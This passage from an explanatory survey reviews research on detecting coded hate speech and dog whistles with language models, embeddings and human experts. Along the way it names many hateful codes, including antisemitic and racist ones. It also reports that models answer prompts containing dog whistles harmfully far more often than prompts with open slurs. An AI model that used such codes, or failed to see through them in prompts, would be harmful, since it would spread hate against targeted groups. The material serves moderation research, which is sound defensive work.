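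Kruk and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases may have affected the data and that they sacrificed recall for precision. Hand-labelling a random sample of rejected passages would give an estimate of how much is missing. Switching models alone would not solve the problem, because another model would have its own gaps. Gemini was the best at naming and defining dog whistles in the earlier test, but it was less consistent from run to run and blocked some answers about passages with words such as "terrorists" and "groomers".

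The researchers introduced other gaps to reduce computing costs. They left "federal reserve" out of the congressional data because an initial search found many ordinary uses and no coded ones. They also sampled fewer Reddit comments containing "based" and "single". Operation Google showed that moderators need the most help with common words like these.

### How models of 2025 and 2026 do

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested three newer models on a task similar to open detection. The models had to find coded expressions in 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained at least one. The posts included coded language of any kind, such as emoji that stand for "porn star", so the results are not specific to hate speech.

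Every prompt included four examples. Some also described ways of hiding a meaning, such as changing a word's spelling or giving an existing word a new sense. The table compares prompts without these descriptions to prompts that included the researchers' own list of 11 methods. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Posts classified correctly, no list | Posts classified correctly, with list | Coded expressions found, no list | Coded expressions found, with list |
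|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 84.3 | 48.3 | 62.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 61.8 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 53.4 | 58.9 |

The prompt made much less difference than it had for GPT-3, although even the plainest prompt in this test asked about coded language. With the list, the models still missed between 34% and 41% of the coded expressions. GPT-5.4 also wrongly marked more expressions as coded, which lowered its precision for individual expressions from 79.1% to 70.7%.

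Narrower lists from earlier research sometimes made the models less accurate than having no list. A moderation policy that describes only a few kinds of coded language could have the same effect.

The choice of model also affects which errors a platform makes. When *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded Chinese reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, Qwen2.5-7B the highest precision and DeepSeek-V3.2 the best F1.

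Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, tested how models respond when nobody tells them to look for a hidden meaning. They put terms from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary into 50 templates, one of which asks how the model would join an online discussion about the term, and did the same with openly offensive terms for comparison. Across ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, dog whistles drew harmful answers about four times as often as openly offensive terms. Larger models were not consistently safer.

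Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers, and people agreed with its scores in 92.6% of 500 cases. However, an answer about a dog whistle counted as harmful if it seemed harmless but supported the hidden meaning, while an answer about an offensive term had to be openly harmful. Some of the failures may therefore have been sensible answers about a term's ordinary meaning. This makes the fourfold difference a poor estimate of how much more dangerous coded prompts are, but it suggests that training a model to refuse open insults gives it little protection against coded ones.

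### Learning a code from its use

A language model may learn a code from posts by people who use it or from articles that expose it. A model that depends on articles will not recognize a code until somebody has written about it. Mendelsohn and colleagues could not tell which source GPT-3 had relied on, since its training data probably included both. Their glossary is also skewed toward exposed codes, because they needed a source to explain each term. But GPT-3 failed to recognize "Skype" and "Yahoo", even though reporters had explained their coded meanings in 2016.

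Kruk and colleagues tested whether examples help GPT-4 define dog whistles. They asked it for definitions with and without three to seven passages that used each term in its coded sense. GPT-4 gave fully correct definitions for 69.2% of the terms in both cases. Including partly correct definitions, the figure was 84.6% without the passages and 92.3% with them. The dataset that supplied the passages had only 13 terms, so this is a difference of one term.

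de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, found a much larger effect with words from two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. They asked Llama 3.3 to define the words, and sociology researchers who specialize in these groups judged the answers. For Incels, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the prompt contained only the word and a definition of in-group language. With full instructions and ten posts that contained the word, 90.3% were correct. The instructions named the forum and its ideology, which may have helped, but adding the posts brought a substantial further improvement. For Stormfront, ten posts gave 73.5% correct definitions, only slightly more than a single post.

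A model can therefore work out many meanings from use, but some codes offer few clues. Words on Incels often have recognizable parts, as in "gymcel", and many signal membership more than they hide a meaning. Stormfront users rely more on symbols and acronyms. Llama 3.3 expanded "KLASP" in one post as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", when it stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". The context suggested loyalty but not the exact words.

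The examples also have to use the term in its coded sense. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts that de Kock and colleagues supplied were about actual helicopters. To teach a model a code from posts, an operator first has to separate coded uses from ordinary ones, which is difficult when nobody knows the code yet. When the task was to decide whether a word was in-group language at all, most models given example posts caught more of the in-group words but also mislabelled more ordinary ones.

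None of these tests shows how much text about the terms was already in the models' training data. Mendelsohn and colleagues proposed an experiment that would control whether the training data contained explanations of a term or only examples of its use.

### An American list compiled by outsiders

Mendelsohn and colleagues say they are outsiders to nearly all of the groups whose terms they collected. Insiders have little reason to correct the list, since a code becomes less useful when outsiders understand it. The glossary therefore reflects what journalists, academics and wiki editors happened to notice. It has only one misogynistic entry, while an expert working with de Kock and colleagues confirmed 1,401 in-group words on the Incels forum. Many of those words only show that the writer is a member, and 570 contain one of seven common word parts, but the contrast still suggests that the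 glossary covers misogynist codes poorly.

The glossary's entries are all in English and mostly come from American politics and culture, so it leaves out terms such as the Swedish *återvandring*. A term is either in the list or not, although some are more widely known than others or more often used in their coded sense. The glossary does not measure how familiarity or coded use changes over time.

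Some entries began as ordinary words among the people they now target or mock. Antisemites use "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person, to signal to each other, and "baby mama" comes from African American English. A filter that treated every match as hateful would penalize Jewish and Black people for using their own vocabulary. Mendelsohn and colleagues also warn that a tool for detecting coded language could be turned against people under authoritarian governments who use such language to avoid censorship.

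The public can submit new terms to the glossary, but someone has to notice them first. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) tests whether software can find dog whistles that are not yet on a list.

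## The FETCH! benchmark for finding codes nobody has listed

The FETCH! benchmark gives a system some known dog whistles and tests whether it can find others in a large collection of posts. EarShot, a system developed alongside the benchmark, scored higher than earlier methods. But on a collection of tweets, its best version found only about 1.5% of the dog whistles it was looking for, and nine in ten of its suggestions were wrong. Researchers at American University use similar software to find possible antisemitic codes, which experts then check.

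### Recognition and discovery

GPT-4's task for Silent Signals was recognition. Given a term, it decided whether a passage used it in its coded sense. In discovery, the system starts with posts and has to find the coded term without being given it. *Making FETCH! Happen* illustrates the difference with "cosmopolitan". A system that knows the word can distinguish the cocktail from the coded meaning, but would miss the code if people shortened it to "cosmos".

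A filter that works from a list can't catch a code until someone adds it. Suppose people use a code for twelve months and the list's editors take nine months to notice it. Even a filter that recognized every listed code would catch only the uses in the last three months. A list can fall behind quickly, since Operation Google's participants drew up a set of codes within about two days of Jigsaw's announcement.

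### Comparing how two communities use a word

An early attempt to find unlisted coded words assumed that extremists use such words differently from everyone else. Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017), in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, began with articles from two white supremacist websites. They matched 18 of the writers to Twitter accounts, mapped the network of users who followed those accounts or were followed by them, and collected tweets from about 20,000 randomly chosen users in it. Some of these users were probably critics or journalists, since people also follow accounts they oppose. For comparison, the researchers took about 10 million tweets from Twitter's random sample and removed any that contained a known hate word.

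They then trained two kinds of word embeddings. One places words close together if they tend to occur near each other, as "Skype" and "phone" do, and the other if they play the same grammatical role, as "Florida" and "Texas" do. The table shows the four words closest to "skypes" in each.

| | Ordinary tweets | Extremist texts |
|---|---|---|
| Words that occur near it | skyped, FaceTime, skype-ing, phone | chat, Dropbox, a slur for Jews, Line |
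| Words that play the same role | WhatsApp, Line, Snapchat, iMessage | cockroaches, a dated word for Black people, Facebook, animals |

In ordinary tweets, the words that play the same role as "skypes" are all messaging services. In the extremist texts, they include a group of people and two words that racists use to dehumanize people. "Facebook" is still among them because some extremists were writing about the actual service. One text demanded that "skypes and googles" be expelled from "our homelands", a demand usually made about people. A human reviewer can see from these similar words that "skypes" deserves a closer look, although the program does not learn that it means Jews.

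To search for codes they did not already know, Taylor and colleagues started with known hate words from Hatebase and built a network of the words closest to them. They ranked the network's words with PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages by their links, and dropped those more common in ordinary tweets than in extremist texts. A remaining word became a strong candidate if at least one of its five closest neighbours, in either kind of embedding, was a known hate word. They found 55 strong candidates and 262 weaker ones.

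The researchers then had about 50 people rate how likely tweets and headlines containing certain words were to be hate speech. They chose eight possible codes and added two control words. For nine of the ten words, the majority rating of the extremist texts agreed with the researchers' own label. Readers can therefore often recognize a hateful use from context without an explanation of the code. But because the researchers picked the words by hand, the test doesn't show how many of the 317 candidates were real codes.

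### Guessing a hidden word

Another approach is euphemism detection, for which Zhu and colleagues published a self-supervised method in 2021 that learns from raw text without human labels. According to *Making FETCH! Happen*, the program blanks out a known euphemism in sentences that contain it and has a model such as BERT guess the missing word. The most likely guesses become candidate euphemisms.

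In "We need to end the ___ experiment", the model might fill the gap with "globalist", but also with "failed" or "social". It can only predict single tokens from its vocabulary, so it misses phrases and many new spellings. In a follow-up, Zhu and Bhat first extracted common phrases from the posts, then used the model to score how well each one fit the gap.

### The FETCH! task

Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues created FETCH! ("Finding Emergent Dog Whistles Through Common Habitats") to compare such methods on the same data. Their paper, *Making FETCH! Happen*, appeared at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual conference in July 2025. The known terms come from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary. For each collection of posts, the researchers randomly chose 20% of the terms that occur in it as seeds, with a similar mix of short and long phrases, and hid the other 80% for the system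 to find.

| Collection | Number of posts | How common dog whistles are | Terms to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | About 16,000 | In every post, according to GPT-4 | 238 |
| Gab | About 300,000 | More common than on most platforms | 243 |
| Twitter | 7 million | One post in seven contains the wording of a listed term | 136 |

The numbers in the last column are inferred from the published recall figures. The paper counts 77 listed terms on Gab, but its recall figures for Gab do not fit a number that small.

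The Reddit posts are the ones in Kruk and colleagues' Silent Signals dataset. Gab is a social network popular with the far right. For Twitter, the researchers randomly selected 1 million tweets that contained a listed term and 6 million that didn't, from about a billion tweets from 2017 to 2022. Listed terms are almost certainly more common in this collection than in ordinary tweets, though the researchers call it realistic.

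A suggestion counts as correct only if it exactly matches a hidden term or one of its listed variants. Recall covers only terms that occur in the collection. The two measures are combined into an F0.5 score, which gives precision *P* more weight than recall *R* because human reviewers would have to check every suggestion:

F0.5 = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*)

### How EarShot works

Earlier methods search for words similar to the seeds, while EarShot searches for similar posts. It works in three steps:

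1. EarShot computes an embedding of every post and stores these in a database.
2. For each post that contains a seed term, EarShot retrieves the most similar other post. The two posts may have a topic or an attitude in common without sharing any words.
3. EarShot extracts possible dog whistles from the retrieved posts.

The researchers tried two versions of the last step. In DIRECT, a language model receives a definition of dog whistles and lists any it finds in the post. In PREDICT, a hate speech classifier or a language model first discards posts that seem harmless. A keyword extractor then picks out the most important words in the remaining posts as suggestions. PREDICT takes less computing power because the language model, if it uses one, only has to answer yes or no.

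The researchers compared EarShot with the methods of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhu and Bhat, and with Word2Vec, a widely used method for making word embeddings. The Word2Vec approach took the ten words closest to each seed, then the ten closest to each of those, and so on for up to ten rounds. It did best when it stopped after one or two rounds.

The table gives precision and recall in percent for the version of each method with the highest F0.5. For PREDICT, that version uses a hate speech classifier, which scored slightly higher than a language model.

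| System | Reddit: precision / recall | Gab: precision / recall | Twitter: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 5.5 / 8.4 | 1.6 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 1.5 |
| Guessing a hidden word | 2.0 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 9.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 |
| Guessing a hidden phrase | 1.9 / 3.4 | 0 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.7 |
| EarShot PREDICT | 14.9 / 13.5 | 14.8 / 1.7 | 10.0 / 1.5 |
| EarShot DIRECT | 20.3 / 56.3 | 3.0 / 13.6 | 0.9 / 60.3 |

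DIRECT had the highest F0.5 on Reddit (23.3), and PREDICT had the highest on Gab (5.7) and Twitter (4.6). But PREDICT's lead is based on very few terms. Its percentages are consistent with four correct terms out of 27 suggestions on Gab and two out of 20 on Twitter. Word2Vec also found two terms on Twitter, but its list of suggestions was longer.

The researchers picked the best settings for each method after seeing the scores. They had hundreds of combinations to choose from for PREDICT and about 30 for Word2Vec. With so few correct terms, some of PREDICT's advantage could be luck.

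### Why the results differ between platforms

The Reddit collection makes discovery easy because every post EarShot could retrieve supposedly contains a dog whistle. It may also favour DIRECT. GPT-4 chose the posts, and DIRECT's prompt comes from Kruk and colleagues' work, so the collection may consist largely of dog whistles that a language model can recognize.

On Twitter, most posts contain no dog whistle, but DIRECT's language model often listed some anyway. DIRECT found about 82 of the 136 terms, but a reviewer would have had to read more than 100 suggestions for each correct one. Its F0.5 was 1.2, below Word2Vec's 2.5. Of the three language models compared, Llama 2 13B did best on Reddit and Gab but found nothing on Twitter.

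PREDICT makes fewer suggestions, but its classifier tends to keep openly hateful posts. On Gab it mostly returned explicit slurs, while Word2Vec found subtler terms, such as "Baltimore" as a disparaging reference to Black people. A classifier trained on open hate is therefore a poor way to choose which posts to search for coded hate.

No system found any of the emoji in the glossary. The systems also missed ordinary phrases with a second meaning, such as "Federal Reserve", and had more trouble with recent terms than with old ones. One recent term was "jogger", which racists began using for Black people after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery in 2020. EarShot did find a few newer terms on Reddit, including "genderist", but it may not have discovered all of them from the posts, because the glossary could have been in its language models' training data.

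### Real discoveries that count as errors

FETCH! hides terms from the systems, but the researchers need to know those terms to score the answers. If a system finds a code that is missing from the glossary, it counts as an error and lowers the system's precision. The system best at finding new codes could therefore score lower than one that finds only codes already in the glossary.

The researchers read EarShot's suggestions to look for such cases. On Gab they found "Wakanda", the fictional African country in the film *Black Panther*, in posts such as "I hate Wakandans", where it replaced a slur for Black people. On Reddit they found "zogbots", an insult for people supposedly controlled by a "Zionist Occupied Government". They found nothing new on Twitter.

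Some of the other finds are less convincing. The researchers counted "brainwashing" as a new dog whistle, partly because of a post that used it next to an open slur for Jews. The slur makes the post antisemitic, but "brainwashing" may have had its ordinary meaning. Reviewers who know that a post is hateful can easily read a hidden meaning into its other words.

A system can also score on the benchmark by finding terms that a moderator could not use. On Gab and Twitter, the researchers located dog whistles by their wording alone, so "Google" counts as a term to find even if every post that mentions it is about the company. A system therefore gets a point for suggesting "Google" for the wrong reason and loses recall for correctly ignoring it. The researchers acknowledge that human-labelled collections would be more accurate.

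A fairer test would have experts judge a random sample of each system's suggestions, including those missing from the glossary. This would give a better estimate of precision, but not of recall, because nobody knows how many undiscovered codes a collection contains.

### Software and experts at American University

In American University's Unmasking Antisemitism project, Wendy Melillo leads a team that reads posts for coded language, and Nathalie Japkowicz leads one that builds software, according to the university's *About the Project*. Jeff Gill's team uses surveys to study which terms spread to the general public.

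The software resembles Taylor and colleagues' method. Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media*, searched lightly moderated platforms for 16 known antisemitic expressions and collected 659 posts. The program extracted distinctive and frequent two- and three-word phrases from these posts. It then removed the search expressions, as well as any phrase containing words such as "Jewish", which would not be coded, leaving 94 candidates.

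The team next trained BERT on another 56,000 posts to teach it the vocabulary of these platforms. For each candidate, the program measured how closely the surrounding words resembled the contexts of the known expressions. It repeated this with ten context sizes, from one to ten words on each side, and flagged a candidate if it scored above the median at least nine times.

The team labeled 29 of the 94 candidates antisemitic. The program flagged about 38, of which 24 were correct, for a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.83. This recall excludes any code that the program had already dropped or never extracted. The team had excluded single words from the start because it could not filter them well, so this version could not have found "skypes".

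The team labeled the candidates by looking them up in three glossaries. If a phrase was missing, they searched for it on Google, alone and with the word "antisemitism", and read the first page of results. From these results, they labeled "FEMA camps", a phrase from a conspiracy theory about detention camps for Americans, as antisemitic. A code so new that no website has explained it would probably be labeled harmless. The labels therefore have the same weakness as the FETCH! glossary, although a web search covers more terms.

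The published version, *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection* (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues), tests whether knowing the codes helps a classifier, using 95 antisemitic posts and 37 harmless ones. A BERT classifier that used whole posts caught 83% of the antisemitic ones. Another that used only known codes and the words around them caught 97%. Flagging any post that either classifier flagged caught all 95.

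This combination's reported precision of 0.92 can't be right. The figures for the classifier that looked at codes imply that it wrongly flagged about 34 of the 37 harmless posts, and the combination would have kept all those errors. Its precision could have been at most about 0.74, hardly better than the 0.72 from flagging every post.

### What the experts' time buys

In March 2024 the project held a contest between people and software, which Melillo, Emami and colleagues describe in *Seeking optimal Human/Machine collaborative practice in antisemitic terminology detection*. The material was 47,186 posts that contained at least one of 24 terms the project's readers had identified. Three groups searched them for new terms over 19 days:

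| Group | Members | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Three trained readers | Read a sample of 100 posts per known term |
| Software | One programmer | Ran several versions of the software but did not research the results |
| Mixed | One programmer and one trained reader | The reader checked the software's suggestions |

Eight years after Operation Google, its best-known antisemitic code, "Skype", alone accounted for 45% of the posts. Nearly all of these were about the calling service, so every group soon gave up on them.

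At 100 posts per term, the human group could cover at most 2,400 posts, or about 5% of the collection. The project normally has at least three people judge each post, but to save time the readers split up the posts and worked alone. The programmer's software covered far more posts and returned 815 terms. Before the full evaluation, three experts quickly scanned that list and kept only the 129 terms they all considered relevant, or about one in six.

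The mixed group had only one reader, who was not allowed to look for terms independently, so the comparison did not fairly test how well people and software work together. Melillo and colleagues conclude that each group found valuable terms and that neither people nor software could replace the other.

The project leaders repeated this view in a 2026 article in The Conversation, *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation*. Their pilot project started with 46 terms from the American Jewish Committee's glossary, and trained researchers identified 24 more. These include "1488", which combines a reference to a white supremacist slogan with a code for "Heil Hitler", and "DOTR", for "Day of the Rope", from a neo-Nazi novel. Both terms were in use before the project added them to its list.

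The leaders also found that terms have very different lifespans. "Cultural Marxism" spread into wider use, while a term for the conspiracy theory that COVID-19 vaccines were a Jewish plot soon disappeared. If experts spend weeks confirming a term that is already dying out, their work does little to improve the filter.

The project's app, described in *Unmasking Antisemitism, the AUUA App* (Kikkisetti and Japkowicz, 2025), shortens the search. A user enters keywords and dates, and the app searches posts from 4chan's /pol/ board or the user's own data. It initially returns five related expressions. For any the user selects, it plots how often people used the expression over time and shows the posts that contain it. The user still has to read those posts to decide whether the expression is a code.

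## The Hatevolution tests of models as hateful vocabulary changes

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and moderation services on posts from successive years and on sentences with newly coined words. It concluded that a model's rank on a fixed benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on these tests, but its published scores show moderate agreement between the rankings. Other researchers have tried to keep filters current by retraining them, updating their word lists or letting them search the web.

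### How hateful language changes

A Chinese phrase meaning "spring mountain philosophy" emerged from a televised New Year gala in February 2024 as an insult for people who scheme against the common interest. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, gave a sentence containing it to a model whose training data ended in October 2023. The model made up a meaning for the phrase and misjudged the sentence.

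Old words also acquire new meanings. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) reproduces dictionary quotations that use "snowflake" for someone who feels uniquely special (1996) and for someone too easily offended (2019). Slang that reuses an existing word is particularly hard for language models to detect, according to *From Utterances to Networks* (2026).

The topics and targets of hate change with events. *Hate speech and topic shift in the covid-19 public discourse* (Florio, Basile and Patti, 2021) measured how quickly the main topic of discussion shifted in tweets from Italy's COVID-19 lockdown. A classifier trained on posts about migration would have had few examples of hate about a pandemic in its training data.

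A word can also become more or less offensive while still referring to the same people. Some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the COVID-19 pandemic. Slurs can become less offensive when members of the targeted group reclaim them.

### Posts from 2017 to 2022

For their first experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 3,000 English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset of online attacks. They told the models to classify each post as "respectful" or "toxic", without giving them any examples. Fourteen of the 20 systems generate text, including GPT-4o and several versions of Google's FLAN-T5. The others are four RoBERTa classifiers, Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API.

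The researchers calculated macro F1 for each year and averaged the results, so every year counts equally:

time-sensitive macro F1 = (1/*T*) × (F1 in year 1 + … + F1 in year *T*)

| System | Average macro F1, 2017–2022 | F1 for hateful posts, 2017 | F1 for hateful posts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.603 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 0.683 | 0.748 | 0.557 |
| Perspective | 0.635 | 0.494 | 0.443 |
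| RoBERTa, one round of training | 0.598 | 0.421 | 0.332 |
| RoBERTa, four rounds of training | 0.592 | 0.506 | 0.365 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.540 | 0.685 | 0.525 |
| Moderation API | 0.424 | 0.065 | 0.063 |

The RoBERTa classifiers learned from sentences that people wrote to trick earlier versions. Further rounds of this training did not improve the average score.

Most models became worse at detecting hateful posts over the years and better at recognizing harmless ones. Hatevolution suggests that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" meaning ham, and miss newer ones, such as its use as a political insult.

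A fall in the share of hateful posts explains much of the pattern. The Moderation API labelled almost nothing as hateful, so its scores give a rough estimate of the share of posts that were harmless. By that estimate, about half of the posts from 2017 were hateful, but only about 30% of those from 2022. That drop alone lowers precision, and therefore F1.

With those proportions, GPT-4o's scores imply a recall of about 80% in both years, so it did not become noticeably worse at catching hate. Its implied false positive rate rose from 30% to about 36%. Even if both rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, its F1 for hateful posts would have fallen from 0.76 to about 0.64. The 2017 scores appear to be based on only about 120 posts.

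All the posts predate October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends, so the experiment doesn't test how the model handles newer language.

### Sentences that differ in one new word

The second experiment uses 341 pairs of sentences from NEO-BENCH, a dataset of words and phrases that emerged between 2020 and 2023. The two sentences in each pair have the same meaning, but only one contains a neologism. The neologism may be a new term ("long covid"), a word built from existing ones ("doomscrolling") or an old word with a new sense ("ice" for vehicles that run on petrol or diesel).

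Here is an invented pair:

- Reference: "I spent all night reading bad news."
- Neologism: "I spent all night doomscrolling."

If a model labels the reference sentence respectful and the neologism sentence toxic, that is a label flip. If its output is valid for the reference sentence but repeats the instruction for the neologism sentence, that is an invalid answer, which the researchers call a hallucination. Each rate is the share of sentence pairs in which the error occurs.

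| System | Label flips | Invalid answers | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 2.9% | not applicable | 0.707 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 0% | 0.664 |
| RoBERTa, one round of training | 3.5% | not applicable | 0.645 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 14.0% | 0.9% | 0.600 |
| FLAN-Alpaca-large | 4.0% | 10.9% | 0.563 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% | 0.9% | 0.489 |
| Moderation API | 0% | not applicable | 0.484 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0% | 1.2% | 0.250 |

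Six of the 20 systems flipped their answer in more than 10% of pairs. But a low rate is not necessarily good. The Moderation API never flipped because it gave every sentence the same label. DeepSeek gave invalid answers to 97.65% of the sentences with neologisms, but its invalid-answer rate looks low because the measure excludes pairs in which the model also failed on the reference.

The Moderation API's score implies that only about 6% of the sentences, or roughly 21 pairs, were hateful. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether a new word makes a model misclassify a harmless sentence, and gives little evidence of whether the model would catch a new slur.

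The flips also do not clearly depend on how new a word is. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, flipped in about 12% of pairs with words from 2020, 22% with words from 2021 and 12% with words from 2022.

### Whether fixed benchmarks predict the rankings

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ran the 20 systems on four fixed benchmarks: HateCheck, Latent Hatred, Dynabench, whose sentences people wrote to trick classifiers, and HateXplain, another set of labelled texts. They compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated:

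ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems. The published coefficients range from −0.31 to 0.19, and the researchers concluded that the fixed benchmarks were unreliable predictors.

Coefficients recalculated from the published scores are very different from the published ones. For HateCheck and the yearly test, the squared rank differences add up to 396, so ρ = 1 − 2,376/7,980, or about 0.70, but the published figure is −0.27. The table compares all eight published coefficients with values recalculated from macro F1 rankings of the systems on both tests.

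| Benchmark | Yearly test, published | Yearly test, recalculated | Neologism test, published | Neologism test, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| Latent Hatred | −0.28 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

Systems that do well on the benchmarks therefore tend to do well on the time-sensitive tests too. The published figures were already weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, because their eight 90% confidence intervals all include zero.

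The agreement is still far from perfect, especially among the best systems. The RoBERTa classifier with four rounds of training ranked first on HateCheck and Latent Hatred but ninth on the yearly test. GPT-4o ranked first on the yearly test but eleventh on Latent Hatred. An operator who chose a filter by its benchmark score could easily pick the wrong one. The passage of time may not explain these differences, since the yearly test also takes its posts from different sources than the benchmarks do.

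### Newer models

Cui and colleagues tested newer models in Chinese, on 368 ordinary sentences and 624 with neologisms. Their data cover insults, sexual euphemisms and references to crime as well as hate speech. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Ordinary sentences | Sentences with neologisms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.8 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.9 | 84.3 |
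| Qwen3-Max | 92.8 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 91.8 | 92.9 |

The models' scores differ by only 1.4 points on ordinary sentences, or about five sentences, but by almost 28 points on neologisms. A fixed test of ordinary toxicity could not have shown which models could recognize the new terms. This supports the concern behind Hatevolution, although it does not repeat the comparison of rankings in English.

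Newer models generally did better, which Cui and colleagues attribute to more recent knowledge. Familiarity with Chinese slang may also matter, since GPT-4o scored below even the small Qwen2.5-7B (70.4%). Qwen3-Max had an advantage because it had helped write the lexicon's example sentences, from which the researchers drew the toxic part of the test.

### Retraining on recent posts

Researchers had measured the effect of time on classifiers before LLM moderators became common. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) studied tweets from Contro l'odio ("Against hate"), an Italian project that monitors hate speech against immigrants. They trained AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, on 11,009 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested it on about 2,000 tweets from each of six later months. They also trained it on all the project's labelled tweets from the months before each test.

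| Test month | Hateful tweets | Macro F1, trained on 2015–2017 | Macro F1, trained on preceding months |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 32.5% | 0.680 | – |
| October 2018 | 17.1% | 0.674 | 0.679 |
| November 2018 | 15.8% | 0.642 | 0.694 |
| December 2018 | 15.9% | 0.628 | 0.704 |
| January 2019 | 9.8% | 0.610 | 0.687 |
| February 2019 | 8.6% | 0.587 | 0.679 |

As in Hatevolution, hateful posts became rarer over the period. If AlBERTo's recall and false positive rate had stayed at their September levels, its score would have fallen to about 0.60 by February anyway, close to the actual 0.587. The lower score alone therefore does not prove that changing language made the classifier worse.

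Comparing the two training sets within a single month is fairer. In February, training on recent tweets instead of old ones raised AlBERTo's score by 0.092, but the share of hateful tweets it caught fell from 71% to 54%. The score rose because the false positive rate fell from about 24% to 9%, which made the model better suited to a month with little hate.

Florio and colleagues recommend training data no more than about six months older than the posts to be classified. That limit is a rough estimate because they could not see how old the training data could be before performance suffered. Their recent training tweets were at most about five months older than the test tweets, and the others were at least eight months older.

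Retraining takes time because the operator has to collect posts, have people label them and train the model. In this experiment, the newest training data always came from the month before the test. Retraining also depends on annotators recognizing new terms, because if they label hateful uses as harmless, the classifier learns to let them through. Florio and colleagues suspect that older examples in the annotators' guidelines made the labels for 2019 less consistent, which may account for some of the apparent fall in hate.

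### Updating the word list

An operator can add a term to a list faster than it can train a new model. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, partly automated this step. They combined existing lists into one of 749 English words, leaving out any that are usually harmless. Their program then looked for words with similar embeddings, and people checked every suggestion and rejected 36%. The longest list, made with BERT embeddings, had 1,433 words.

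On tweets from 2016 and 2017, the new list raised the accuracy of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, from 79% to 85%. Adding the lists to more advanced classifiers had mixed results. On Latent Hatred, the longer list raised Detoxify's accuracy from 80% to 91%, but on the older Hatebase-derived dataset, it lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained on HateXplain from 89% to 83%.

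Ali and colleagues present a fall in accuracy from 90% to 76% between two datasets as evidence that language had changed. Differences in how the researchers chose and labelled the tweets are a likelier explanation, because the older dataset was published in 2017 and the newer one consists of tweets from 2016 and 2017.

The team also ran its filter on 76,378 posts from 2021 and 2022. The filter flagged "typical sigma behavior" because "sigma" was on the new list. The researchers counted this as a success, although the phrase does not attack a protected group. The filter missed a post that called someone one of the "xenophobes and halfwits", because neither word was on the list. The posts had no labels, so the researchers could not calculate error rates.

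The program can suggest a new term only after people have used it often enough in contexts like those of known hate words. A reviewer then has to decide whether it is hateful. Discovery tools such as EarShot also leave this decision to people. With an LLM moderator, an operator can instead add the term to the written policy, but has to know about it first.

### A lexicon with old and new meanings

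Most word lists don't distinguish a word's hateful sense from its ordinary one. Franzese and colleagues built HALTT ("HAte Lexicon Through Time") to record both. It lists 73 neutral and 44 derogatory senses for 19 English terms, including "snowflake" and "pansy". The researchers checked that the terms occurred in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024.

Filtering by frequency and dictionary definitions reduced 21,263 entries from nine existing lists to 522. Two Gemini 3 models were prompted to judge these first as an early 20th-century linguist and then as a modern one. A word was marked as one that may have changed meaning if a model classified it as offensive in only one role.

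Answers from different runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20%, so the researchers ran each model ten times, pooled its answers and kept the 23 words that both models had found. They removed four after reading dictionary definitions and examples.

All five words that the researchers had chosen as a check were among the 23. One was "snowflake", but the prompt for the early 20th-century linguist had already stated that this word was not offensive, so its appearance in the results doesn't show that the method works.

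HALTT cannot date the changes precisely because it has no texts from 1965 to 2000 and its word counts do not separate a term's senses. "Snowflake" occurs 10,836 times in the newspapers and 1,923 times in the online posts, but these figures include uses that refer to snow. All 19 terms became more offensive, which the researchers attribute to their sources, since newspapers rarely printed slurs and many of the posts come from extremist forums. HALTT therefore has no examples of reclaimed slurs.

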